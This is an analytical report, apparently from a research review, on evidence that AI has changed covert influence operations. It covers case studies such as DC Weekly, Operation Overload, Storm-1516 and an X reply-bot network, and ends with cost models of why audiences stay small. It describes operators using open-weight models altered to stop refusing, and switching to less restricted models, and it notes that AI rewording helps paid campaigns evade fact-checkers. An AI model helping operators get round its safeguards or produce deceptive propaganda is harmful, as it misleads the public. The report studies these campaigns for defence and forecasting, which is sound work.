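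At first the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a highly partisan American site, and changed little except the name of the outlet. The copying stopped on 20 September 2023. Searches for phrases from the new articles found no match, but the researchers could still trace many of the articles to a source published the same day because they shared its facts, quotations and pictures. One article from that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News. The date of adoption is therefore much more certain than in most cases, where outsiders can only guess when an operator started using AI.

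#### More articles from more sources

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as earlier in the year. Together with the total, this implies that output rose from 65–80 articles a day to 160–195.

The researchers used an earlier, busier period as a cautious baseline because output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which looks for a jump in weekly output at the date of adoption, and found a significant increase. But this method relies on the weeks closest to the switch, and the site was unusually quiet just before it, so the method may exaggerate the gain. The ratio of 2.4 is the safer figure, although the main article gives no margin of error for it.

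The most likely reason AI increased output is that the operators had been short of suitable articles to copy. Copying an article is even quicker than having a model rewrite it, but only a few partisan sites published news with the slant they wanted. With a model, they could take a story from Fox News or a Russian state outlet, translate it if necessary, and add the slant themselves. Some of their instructions leaked into the published text, including one to favour Republicans and another to be cynical about NATO. The operators also had AI score possible source articles for importance. A Fox News story about alleged abuses at the American tax agency scored 75.

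The leaked instructions suggest that nobody read those articles before they went online. In Musser's cost model, a worker reviews every output, and that worker's wages make up most of the cost. Without the worker, 195 articles would cost only about $20 a day, even if each cost ten times as much to generate as Musser assumed for a short post. Skipping the review also meant that the operators published evidence of what they were doing.

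This is good evidence that AI made the operation more efficient, but we can't tell by how much because the operators' costs are unknown. If they had doubled their staff in September, output per person would have risen by only 20%.

The news may also have increased output. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, 17 days after the switch, which gave any site that recycles news more to recycle. Output from those 17 days would help separate the effect of the news from that of AI, as would figures from a similar site that kept copying by hand. If the earlier slowdown happened because the operators were busy building the new system, adopting AI reduced output at first, but the loss would have been small. If output had halved for two months, the faster pace afterwards would have made up the loss in about three weeks.

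#### A wider range of topics

The researchers also found that the site's content became more varied. They used a statistical method that sorts words into topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated the entropy of each article,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero if an article is entirely about one topic, and rises as the article is spread over more of them. With 28 topics, average entropy went up from 0.29 to 0.45. It also went up with every other number of topics the researchers tried, from 4 to 48.

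Average entropy measures the variety of topics within a typical article, not across the site. A site that published one article on each of 28 topics would have an average entropy of zero if every article kept to its topic. The change in sources is more direct evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics.

The site's coverage changed. The researchers had another model score articles from June and October, from 0 to 1, on how well they fitted a description. The average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. International news also rose, while American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for articles about Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted this mix, but the researchers could not rule out that it was an accidental result of using different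 sources.

#### Equally persuasive articles

To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and divided them among 880 American adults. Each person read one article, said how much they agreed with its main claim, and rated the website's credibility.

Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI versions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513), a difference that chance could easily produce. The 95% confidence interval calculated from these two figures runs from about 0.02 in one direction to 0.05 in the other, so a large loss of credibility is unlikely.

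The true uncertainty is probably greater than the margins of error, which allow for differences between readers but not for the possibility that ten articles may not represent the thousands that the site published in each period. The copied articles came from working partisan outlets, so the survey compares AI with professional writers, not with what the operators could have written themselves. Forecasters expected AI to make propaganda more persuasive. On this site, the operators seem to have published far more while staying about as persuasive as before, which matches what Goldstein and colleagues found with GPT-3 in a survey.

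#### The missing readers

The study did not measure how many people read the site, but some of its stories spread widely. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. That claim was one of the planted stories, while the thousands of rewritten news articles mostly served to make the site look like a real newspaper.

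AI may have increased reach indirectly if that background made people more willing to believe and share the planted stories. The survey can't test this, because people rated the site after reading a single article, without browsing a busy home page. Readers who follow a link from social media may not look at the home page either, though a journalist or a politician's assistant might. Researchers could compare how widely the planted stories spread before and after 20 September, but there are little more than a dozen stories, so they could detect only a very large difference.

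The operators seem to have been satisfied with the method. Within months of the BBC's report, similar sites that also used AI appeared under the names of other American cities. This shows that the method was easy to repeat. It is weaker evidence that the method attracted readers, because an operator may repeat something easy without knowing whether it works.

### Operation Overload

Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, is a longer-running Russian campaign that adopted AI gradually. Its operators make fake news reports with the logos of real outlets, post them on Telegram and X, and then email fact-checkers to ask whether the reports are true. They seem to want the fakes debunked, because debunking a story also spreads it. When a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one email, the sender asked whether the journalist's work could "be seen by as many people as possible".

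*Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) describes the campaign when people still made most of its material by hand. The researchers, from the Finnish software company CheckFirst and the nonprofit Reset Tech, collected more than 250 fakes from August 2023 to April 2024. The operators assembled videos from old YouTube clips and stock footage. They also produced pictures of political graffiti on European walls. The researchers examined 53 of these pictures and found signs of forgery in 42. Hannes Mareen, an image forensics researcher at Ghent University, thought a designer had probably drawn the graffiti and blended it into real photographs. AI tools of the time struggled with lettering and perspective, and one design included a fish from *The Simpsons*. The operators reused the graffiti in every format, which the researchers took as a sign that it was expensive to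 make.

Even then, many of the campaign's newer X accounts had AI-generated profile photos. By the summer of 2024 the operators were also circulating AI-generated fake documentaries about the Paris Olympics, according to CheckFirst's September 2024 update, *Operation Overload*. So the campaign has no single date of adoption, and we can only compare an earlier period with a later one in which AI was common.

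Gilbert (2025), in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, reports the later figures from CheckFirst and Reset Tech. The campaign produced 587 different fakes between September 2024 and May 2025, most of them with the help of AI. The table gives the published counts as monthly rates. It has two rows for total fakes because the 2024 report and Gilbert's article give different figures for the earlier period.

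| What researchers counted | Earlier period | Later period | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes, using the 2024 report's figure | Over 250 in 9 months | 587 in 8 months | 2.6 times |
| Fakes, using Gilbert's figure | 230 in 12 months | 587 in 8 months | 3.8 times |
| Videos | Over 150 in 10 months | 367 in 8 months | 3.1 times |
| Emails sent | About 71,000 in 9 months | Up to 170,000 in 8 months | 2.7 times |
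| Organisations emailed | Nearly 250 | More than 240 | About the same |

Output clearly grew, but it is unclear how much of the growth came from AI. The number of emails grew about as fast as the number of fakes, even though Gilbert reports that AI did not write the emails' text. The operation may simply have been expanding. Emails are an imperfect comparison, because ordinary software can send any number of them and the operators may have sent more to promote the additional fakes. Still, operators who sent many more emails without AI might well have found a way to make more videos without it too.

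Part of the increase may also come from better detection. Researchers studying Overload could count only the fakes they found, and by 2025 they had been following the campaign for over a year and knew of more than 600 Telegram channels that carried its material. The *DC Weekly* researchers, by contrast, had nearly every article on the site.

AI's effect on the type of material is easier to see. The earlier videos often took real footage of public figures out of context. In February 2025 the operators took a video of Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, talking about a prize she had won, and used a cloned voice to make her appear to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD. They also used Flux, a publicly available image generator, to make pictures of Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. *AI-powered propaganda*, an analysis by Debunk.org of material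 it had received from the campaign, found that AI-generated images were the largest subcategory. Image generators let someone without design skills make a new picture in seconds. But these examples involve generated images and voices, so Overload is weaker evidence about language models than *DC Weekly* is.

#### Views, bots and one hit

The earlier campaign had some success without much AI. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* summary of the 2024 report counts more than 250 fact-checking articles that mentioned the fakes. If the operators wanted fact-checkers to publish, a count of such articles from the later period would be the best measure of whether AI increased the campaign's reach. In the later period, the operators did not email more organisations, but they sent each one far more messages, about 700 on average over eight months.

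Most of the available social media figures are from the later period. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London, found 48 accounts that spread false claims about the German election of February 2025. According to its report *Coordinated disinformation network uses AI, media impersonation to target German election*, these accounts had 2.5 million views, but most of the engagement came from bots. When Overload reached TikTok in May 2025, 13 accounts received three million views before the platform acted.

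Views like these may be worth very little. For NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation*, researchers testing the market for fake engagement bought 206,234 views and 17,442 comments for €252. At that rate, three million views would cost less than €4,000. Nobody has shown that Overload bought its TikTok views, but some of its posts there had more likes than views, which is a sign of manipulation.

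ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) covers about 300 accounts from April to June 2025 and reports no substantial engagement from real users. Bluesky is probably the best measure of real engagement, because ISD detected no bots there. Posts there averaged less than one like.

The one big exception was a video that falsely accused the American aid agency USAID of paying for celebrities to visit Ukraine. According to ISD (2025), it reached millions of people after accounts unconnected to the operation reposted it. It was one of 135 fakes that ISD collected from early 2025, most of which got little attention. This is the best support in either campaign for the idea that making more fakes produces more hits. If one fake in 135 spreads widely, an operation that makes 28 a month can expect a hit about every five months, and one that makes 73 a month can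 expect one about every two. But one success is far too few to estimate a rate, and the chance may fall as platforms and journalists learn to recognise the fakes.

Changes in moderation make it even harder to compare reach over time. X removed 20% of the posts in ISD's sample for the first quarter of 2025 and 73% for the second. If the audience shrank between those quarters, the removals could be the reason, even if AI had made the fakes more convincing.

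The operators also tailored their posts less as they expanded. English posts rose from 69% to 96% of the total between the two quarters, and posts that impersonated individuals fell by 30 percentage points to 7%. AI had made translation and voice cloning easy, but ISD thought the operators were trying to produce content faster and more simply. Google later noticed suspected voice cloning in the campaign too.

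### Comparing the elections of 2016 and 2024

In *Amplification to Synthesis*, Cho and Yoon (2026) looked for signs of AI over a much longer period. They compared tweets from about seven hours around a presidential debate in September 2016 with tweets from the same hours around a debate in September 2024, and found marked differences.

| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tweets | 1,063 | 132,923 |
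| Original posts | 59% | 93% |
| Retweets | 40% | 0.01% |
| Average word overlap between tweets on the same subject | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Tweets posted in the same second as another, in samples of equal size | 91% | 8% |

Word overlap is the number of words two tweets share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, so identical tweets score 1. A language model can word one message in many ways, so we would expect a low score like the one for 2024 if operators were using one.

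We would also expect it from ordinary people. The 2016 tweets came from accounts linked to Russian trolls, but the 2024 tweets came from a general collection of posts about the election. So the study doesn't follow one operation over time, or even compare two operations. One of its groups of similar tweets from 2024 is about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, which thousands of people and news outlets would have commented on.

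The table's differences in retweets and word overlap are also related, because retweets are exact copies. A collection full of them will have a word overlap close to 1, and one without them will score much lower. The near absence of retweets in 2024 may well come from how the tweets were collected, since people on X still share each other's posts. The low figure for simultaneous posting doesn't point to a new tactic either. If 1,063 unconnected people each posted once at a random moment during those seven hours, about 4% of their posts would share a second with another. The actual figure of 8% is not much higher, and people tend to post at the same moments in a debate.

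One result does look like automation. In a group of 616 similar tweets from 2024, 62.5% appeared in the same second as another tweet from the group, and 26 appeared in a single second. But Cho and Yoon compared this with a group of only 15 tweets from 2016, and they picked the most synchronised group from each year. Spam accounts or scheduling software could produce the same pattern without a language model or a political operator.

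Cho and Yoon say they have not shown that AI caused the changes, citing the different collection methods, the single seven-hour window, and eight years of changes in how people use X. Comparing the 2016 trolls with accounts that investigators had linked to a covert campaign in 2024 would remove the biggest problem. Following one operator through the years when language models became available would be even better.

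## Leaks, outside investigations and election reviews

Journalists, academics and security companies also expose influence operations, including some whose operators run models on their own machines and so leave no record with a developer. If these campaigns did much better than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic caught, takedown reports would understate what operators achieve with AI. At least one, a Russian network called Storm-1516, did do better. Its stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale, according to the security company Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), whereas few of the operations OpenAI has exposed got past Category Two.

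Outside investigators can trace a story from the first account that posts it to the politician who repeats it, regardless of which model the operators used. But they usually start from something that people have already noticed, so they are more likely to find campaigns that succeeded. Leaked documents can reveal campaigns that nobody noticed, although the people who wrote them may exaggerate.

| Campaign | What AI produced | Audience | How the material reached it |
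|---|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy, a Chinese company | Fake personas, according to leaked documents | No reliable figures | Unknown |
| Storm-1516, planted stories | Some of the fake voices and faces | Millions of views, prominent politicians | Influencers, paid accounts, politicians |
| Storm-1516, filler articles | Rewritten news | Little or no sharing in mid-2024 | Fake news sites |
| Bot network on X, 2024 | Replies to real users | Several dozen views for a typical post | Other people's threads |
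| PRISONBREAK, prison video | A fake video of an air strike | Readers of several international news outlets | News coverage |
| 26 YouTube channels | Videos about war and politics | Nearly two billion views | The channels themselves |

### What the GoLaxy documents show

The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts that in April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to a collection of Chinese documents. They came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that publicly offers to collect data and analyse public opinion. According to The New York Times, GoLaxy privately claimed it could also change public opinion for the Chinese government with a "Smart Propaganda System" aimed at individual internet users. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security released nearly 400 pages of the documents in September 2025.

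*The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, describes a company that already deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale, but there is much less evidence that GoLaxy has deployed it than that it wants to. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy allegedly used AI personas before Taiwan's January 2024 election and against critics of Hong Kong's national security law, and that it built its personas with tools including DeepSeek's open reasoning model. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, a year after Taiwan voted, so GoLaxy must have used something else in the Taiwanese campaign, if it ran one.

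Axios does not report how many posts the personas made or how many people read them. It could not verify the documents, which Vanderbilt had not yet released, and GoLaxy denied the claims. The company had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and over 2,000 American public figures. Such profiles could help an operator tailor messages to someone, but they are not evidence that any messages were sent. Benson (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, writes only that GoLaxy "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military.

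The documents are therefore good evidence that a company wanted to sell something like the fleets of personas that Schroeder and colleagues forecast, but weak evidence that it had a working fleet. Researchers could learn more by matching personas in the documents to real accounts and counting the real people who replied to them.

Another leak has the same limitation. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites* (2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The company planned to build fake websites and copies of Wikipedia so that chatbots and search engines would repeat Russian propaganda. The documents don't show whether the plan worked, and finding out would require questioning the chatbots.

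### Storm-1516 and its two kinds of content

Storm-1516 spread the yacht story that appeared on *DC Weekly*. Recorded Future uses "CopyCop" as another name for the network, but VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, treats the two as separate operations that sometimes overlap. Whichever is right, the operators publish many AI-written articles that few people share, and far fewer planted stories, which sometimes spread widely.

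The articles fill fake news sites. Recorded Future attributed more than 300 new websites to the network in the first nine months of 2025. Of 35 aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news. A year earlier, Recorded Future (2024) had found "little to no amplification" of the network's new AI-generated content on social media. The company thought people had probably written the targeted stories.

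Those stories mostly accuse politicians of corruption and other crimes. Bloomberg identified more than 190 of them from August 2023 onwards, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). That is about six a month, so a small team could have written all of them without a language model. In many of them, a supposed witness or victim makes the accusation on video. The operators process the sound and pictures with AI, but VIGINUM found that they sometimes also use amateur actors.

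The stories spread through people who already had a following. The X account Johnny Midnight, which has more than 630,000 followers, posted almost 60 of them, nearly a third of those Bloomberg counted. According to VIGINUM, operators first post a story from disposable or paid accounts and probably place it in foreign media, and pro-Russian figures then amplify it. JD Vance, then a senator, repeated the yacht story when explaining why he opposed further aid for Ukraine. EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* reports that the network's stories have had millions of views in several countries.

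AI may have made some of the witnesses more convincing. We could test this by comparing how far stories spread when they used generated faces or voices and when they used actors. AI may also help explain why the network produced stories twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but the operators had other reasons to work faster, because Hungary was about to vote and Armenia had an election in June.

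An operation seems to need both access to influencers and a story that people want to repeat. REST Media, an anonymous website that researchers have linked to Rybar, promoted its articles through Storm-1516's distribution network for a long time. It closed in March 2026, and Gnida Project reports in *Disinformation update* that most of the site's articles had received fewer than a thousand views. REST Media presented itself as an analytical site, and analysis probably appeals to fewer people than a scandal about a president. The comparison is rough, because people can see a story on X without visiting the website behind it.

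#### Models that no developer can watch

Recorded Future assesses that the operators very likely generate their articles on their own servers, using versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, altered so that they no longer refuse requests. John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, spoke publicly about using such a model, and a French television interview showed one of his scripts calling software that runs models locally. Some articles also contained stray text from the model, including a statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023. According to the US Treasury and The Washington Post, Russian military intelligence paid for the servers.

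Dougan's case fits Musser's prediction about operators switching to open-weight models, but it also shows a drawback of switching. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future found articles that contained a request for clarification instead of rewritten news. The network still reached Category Three or Four. The models it probably used are small, with eight billion parameters, so its success can't have depended on access to the models that write best.

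### A bot network that borrowed its audience

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 X accounts that posted over 130,000 times during the 2024 American election campaign. The accounts posed as conservatives and mostly supported Republicans. Linvill and Warren, of Clemson University, thought an American political group might be responsible.

The network did badly by the usual measures. Its accounts had an average of 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. By mid-September its posts had received a total of 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts.

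But the accounts posted only replies to real users, so people reading those users' threads could see them. Linvill and Warren say that a typical post got several dozen views. If the average was 40, the network got about five million views. The same people may account for many of those views, and some may have scrolled past the replies without reading them. Even so, the network got views by posting many replies, without needing to attract followers.

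The language model probably made a large difference here. At 15 posts an hour, the midpoint of Musser's range, writing 130,000 replies by hand would take about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. A simple program could not have fitted each reply to the post above it, and if it had posted the same slogan everywhere, X might have removed the copies more easily. A small group without a troll farm would probably have managed far fewer replies, so AI may account for most of the five million views. Among the campaigns that outsiders have studied, this is the best evidence that AI-written text increased reach, though only in the weak sense that it appeared on more screens.

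Nobody has shown that the network changed any votes. It made more than 1,200 posts about a Senate primary in Ohio and more than 2,800 about a House primary in Arizona, and the candidate it supported in each race lost. The losses don't settle the matter, since both candidates might have done worse without the bots. Linvill thought AI posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024). The accounts never answered people who replied to them, so they lacked the advantage that chatbots have in persuasion experiments.

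The operators began with an OpenAI model and moved in June 2024 to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions. Output rose sharply that month. The change of model may have contributed to the rise, but the first presidential debate was also in late June, and the network's posting about the presidential race was heaviest after the debate. OpenAI's records could cover at most the early part of the campaign, when the network was less active.

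Linvill later checked a much larger claim by X, which said it had found a Chinese bot farm with 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had attacked American data centres. He found at least 59 of those accounts, which had made 90 posts over a few days and received no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Outside investigators can therefore find failed campaigns too, at least when a platform tells them where to look.

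### PRISONBREAK and the conflict with Iran

On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. While the strikes were reportedly still going on, an X account posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the entrance. Several international news outlets republished it as real.

Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, traced the account to a network of more than 50 accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. They named the network PRISONBREAK and concluded that its most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working for one, though they could not prove this. An important part of their case is the timing, which suggests that the operators knew about the attack in advance.

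The timing also suggests that AI let the operators prepare a video of the explosion before it happened. The fake went online one minute before the first genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers found on X, when editors had little else to show. Conventional special effects might have achieved the same result with more work. AI probably helped the operators reach a large audience, but news outlets provided that audience, and the tool was a video generator rather than a language model.

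The network's other posts did much worse. After the strikes, its accounts told people the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners. One of these posts got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, but the rest got almost no genuine engagement. Iranians did not storm the prison. A fake protest song with AI-generated versions of three famous singers had 466 views on YouTube, although the network shared it in groups on X with over 15,000 members.

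Some videos of people supposedly shouting slogans from their balconies got between 20,000 and 60,000 views, far more than the network's posts normally got. Several of these reused videos that other accounts had posted days earlier, sometimes with the picture cropped or the sound moved to another video. Fittarelli and colleagues could not confirm that the earlier videos were genuine. They also suspected that the operators had paid for promotion. Among the accounts that had reposted a message from a related account, they could examine 83. Of these, 70 appeared to sell engagement, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts.

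Investigators first noticed this network through its accounts' interactions with the prison video, its most successful product. A similar network that never fooled a news outlet might still be running unnoticed, so PRISONBREAK is a poor guide to how often such campaigns succeed.

#### AI channels with audiences of their own

Some AI-generated content does attract a large audience without a famous person or a news outlet to promote it. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 channels that publish political videos in English and Russian. They average about 77 million views each, far more than any campaign in OpenAI's or Anthropic's reports is known to have reached.

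These channels are the strongest counterexample to the idea that AI content can't find an audience. But their owners seem to have wanted views, while covert political campaigns usually want people to believe something in particular. Someone who only wants views can drop a subject when people lose interest, but a propagandist has to keep defending Russia or praising a minister. Some of the channels also existed long before their recent burst of activity, one since 2007, so they may already have had subscribers. To estimate AI's contribution, we would need to know how similar channels with human presenters did over the same months.

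During the 2026 war with Iran, AI-generated influencers also commented on the conflict, often while flirting with the camera. Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026) cites a New York Times count of at least 304 such accounts on TikTok, which promoted President Trump and "America First" politics. Trump reposted material from at least one of them, an avatar that spread false claims about California's governor. His repost would have given that avatar a far larger audience than most of the others were likely to reach. The accounts would count as an influence operation only if someone was secretly coordinating them, and many people could instead have created them independently to make money.

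### Reviews that start with an election

Researchers can reduce the bias towards memorable campaigns by choosing an election and counting all the AI content they can find. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They also argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Britain's Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation in the 2024 British general election, and 11 in that year's European and French elections combined.

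These numbers are low for elections in which tens of millions of people voted. But a list of viral fakes leaves out AI-written comments that nobody recognised as AI, so it is better evidence about deepfakes than about language models. The Clemson network's replies, for example, were mostly opinions and did not need to go viral.

Operators had much better tools by the American midterms of November 2026. From early September, AI-made clips on X showed Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities attacking Democrats. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's finding that Russian operators used bots to make such posts look more popular than they were. Other videos misused the names and photographs of real people to smear two Democratic Senate candidates, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting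 real people* (2026).

NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that researchers and lawmakers saw the operators returning to familiar tactics, despite the new celebrity fakes. All this reporting predates the vote, so it can't show whether the videos affected anybody's choice. It doesn't establish their reach either, because the bots made the public view counts unreliable. X could show how much of the audience came from press coverage by publishing estimates of how many real accounts saw each clip before and after the first news story about it.

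### Uses that a search for deception misses

Madeleine Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, around the two countries' 2024 elections, about how they used AI in politics. Their study, like the one about *DC Weekly*, is called *Generative propaganda*. In both countries they spoke to people who fight propaganda, such as fact-checkers and officials. In India they also spoke to people who make political content, including consultants and influencers.

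Most of the interviewees who worked against propaganda had expected deceptive deepfakes, but these made up a small part of what people did with AI. Indian creators made flattering songs and cartoonish pictures of politicians, and often let viewers see that these were artificial. One consultant said he had deliberately made an image "more cartoony" because supporters cared about the message, not whether the image was real. Candidates authorised copies of their own voices to greet voters or give speeches in other languages. Little of this is covert, so much of it falls outside the definition of an influence operation, but anyone who studies only fakes would underestimate how useful AI has become for political persuasion.

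Other uses were covert. An Indian influencer said ChatGPT could word the same message in many ways, so that fact-checkers would be less likely to recognise a paid campaign. People still did the posting because their labour was cheap. In Taiwan, Ethan Tu, founder of the research organisation Taiwan AI Labs, saw suspicious accounts argue fluently in Chinese on a local forum and in English about American politics. Mistakes in converting between the Chinese characters used on the mainland and those used in Taiwan had long helped investigators spot foreign operations, and AI can remove them. These interviews support the forecasts about efficiency and detection, but they can't measure how many people the messages reached.

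Daepp and colleagues think legal risk and reputation did more to keep deepfakes rare than cost, quality and distribution. They reject the explanation based on those three factors, which they attribute to Kapoor and Narayanan and to Simon and colleagues. After a scandal over a fake video of an Indian actress, one creator stopped making deepfakes for a time and later added watermarks to his work. An influencer said he would lose future clients if they caught him doing something dishonest. Their explanation is convincing for people who work under their own names in the country where they vote. It explains much less about Storm-1516, whose operators live in Russia and can abandon an exposed account. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge this limit for foreign and anonymous operators in general.

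Their point about distribution is also weaker than it looks. They say well-funded campaigns can get around the problem by hiring influencers, paying content farms to publish posts, or messaging voters directly. But if campaigns have to pay for an audience, audiences are still scarce. Paying doesn't always work either. One person in the study hired a network to post supportive comments, then discovered that the same accounts had previously posted for the opposing party.

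## Why test results and observed reach differ, and how to forecast better

Forecasts of what operators would produce have held up better than forecasts of the audiences they would win. The table scores the six claims and splits three of them in two because their halves deserve different verdicts. "Supported" means at least one real campaign provides good evidence. "Not seen" means nobody has published a convincing case, which is weaker than showing that the claim is false. "Cannot be judged" means the data needed to decide are missing.

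| Claim | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Operators publish much more | *DC Weekly* published 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting AI | Supported |
| Publishing more brings more readers | AI-written replies got a network on X an estimated five million views, but the French agency's 8,913 articles drew little engagement | Partly supported |
| Each usable post costs much less | One person in Bangladesh generated 300 false stories, but no operation's costs before and after AI are public | Partly supported |
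| More groups run influence operations | Takedown reports include small firms and individuals, but there is no comparable count from before ChatGPT | Cannot be judged |
| AI-written messages change more minds than the operators' own | *DC Weekly*'s AI articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones | Not seen |
| Operators tailor messages to groups and individuals | An Iranian exile group imitated an activist in private chats with his contacts | Supported |
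| Tailored messages work better in campaigns | Conversation helped in large British experiments, but no campaign has comparable data | Cannot be judged |
| AI personas run campaigns with little supervision | The Bangladeshi program ran largely by itself, and Claude chose how one network's accounts reacted to posts | Partly supported |
| AI personas build audiences that human-run operations could not | No published case | Not seen |

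The verdict on persuasiveness is based on comparing AI with what operators would otherwise publish, which is mostly posts and articles. In those formats, models have only matched people, although leading models now out-argue champion debaters.

New entrants are hard to judge because OpenAI only began reporting the networks it disrupted in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40, including scammers and hackers.

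### How much more activity cheap text can buy

Suppose an operation spends a share s of its budget on content and the rest on things like accounts, web hosting, advertising and managers. If AI makes content k times cheaper, the same activity costs 1 − s + s/k of what it used to. The same budget therefore buys

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as much activity. (Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when only one part of it speeds up.)

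With k = 10 and s = 0.2, the result is 1/(0.8 + 0.02), or about 1.2 times as much activity. With s = 0.8, it is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times. The values in the table are illustrative, because no operation has published its budget in this form. A k of 4 is close to the midpoint of Musser's estimates when three-quarters of outputs are usable.

| Share of budget spent on content | Content 4 times cheaper | Content 10 times cheaper | Content free |
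|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |

An operator in the top row gains very little from a better model. Even if text were free, activity would increase by only a quarter, so test scores could rise from mediocre to perfect without investigators noticing a change in the campaign.

If *DC Weekly*'s budget stayed the same, the site must have been further down the table. To publish 2.4 times as much, it would have had to spend at least 58% of its budget on content (1 − 1/2.4), even if the AI cost nothing. That is plausible for a site that mostly republished news. But the operators had also been short of suitable articles to copy, which the formula does not account for.

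The formula also assumes that operators expand everything in proportion, but they may not. An operator who keeps the same content budget can publish ten times as many articles without buying more distribution. The French agency's network, with thousands of articles and hardly any readers, looks like the result of such a choice.

Operators could instead spend the savings on distribution, which could increase reach a great deal. If content became ten times cheaper, an operation that spends $80 of every $100 on content could produce the same articles for $8. That would leave $92 for distribution instead of $20, or 4.6 times as much. An operation that spent only $20 on content could raise its distribution spending from $80 to $98, a gain of about a fifth. Takedown reports don't show any operator moving money in this way, but they rarely include budgets, so it may have happened.

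Posting more doesn't necessarily reach more people either, because the same few followers may see all the posts. And some operators already had plenty of text. Quelle and colleagues mention the Moscow-based Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million articles on some 150 sites in 2024. That is about 66 articles per site per day, so a shortage of articles probably isn't what limits its audience.

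Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that automation lowers the cost of hacking but leaves the potential payoff "largely unchanged", so targets that used to be marginal become worth attacking. The equivalent for influence operations would be more campaigns on minor subjects, such as a Kenyan electricity tariff. If so, AI could increase the number of operations while the typical audience stayed small, and ratings of individual campaigns would not show the increase.

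### Four explanations for the missing audiences

There are at least four explanations for why capable models have not brought operators large audiences. These explanations lead to different predictions, so we can compare them with the evidence.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution is the lasting constraint | Reach depends on the channel, whichever model writes the text | New accounts regularly win audiences with AI-written posts |
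| Operators are slow to adopt AI | The heaviest users do best, and reach grows as others catch up | Heavy users still have few readers after a long time |
| Safeguards and bans hold reach down | Operators with unmonitored models reach more people | Operations fail just as often after getting around a refusal or ban |
| Successes go unseen | Leaks and outside investigations reveal large audiences for AI content | Thorough searches find few such cases |

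Distribution fits the evidence best, although each of the others explains part of it.

#### Distribution is the constraint

Both campaigns that were rated highly in October 2026 reached people through news outlets, so their ratings are weak evidence that AI has overcome the distribution problem. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to write both articles and social media comments, but the articles got a Four and the comments got a Two, as we would expect if the channel mattered most.

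News outlets also carried covert material before the models of 2026 existed. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that a Chinese operator had placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American outlets. The company had not previously seen a Chinese operator do this in the region.

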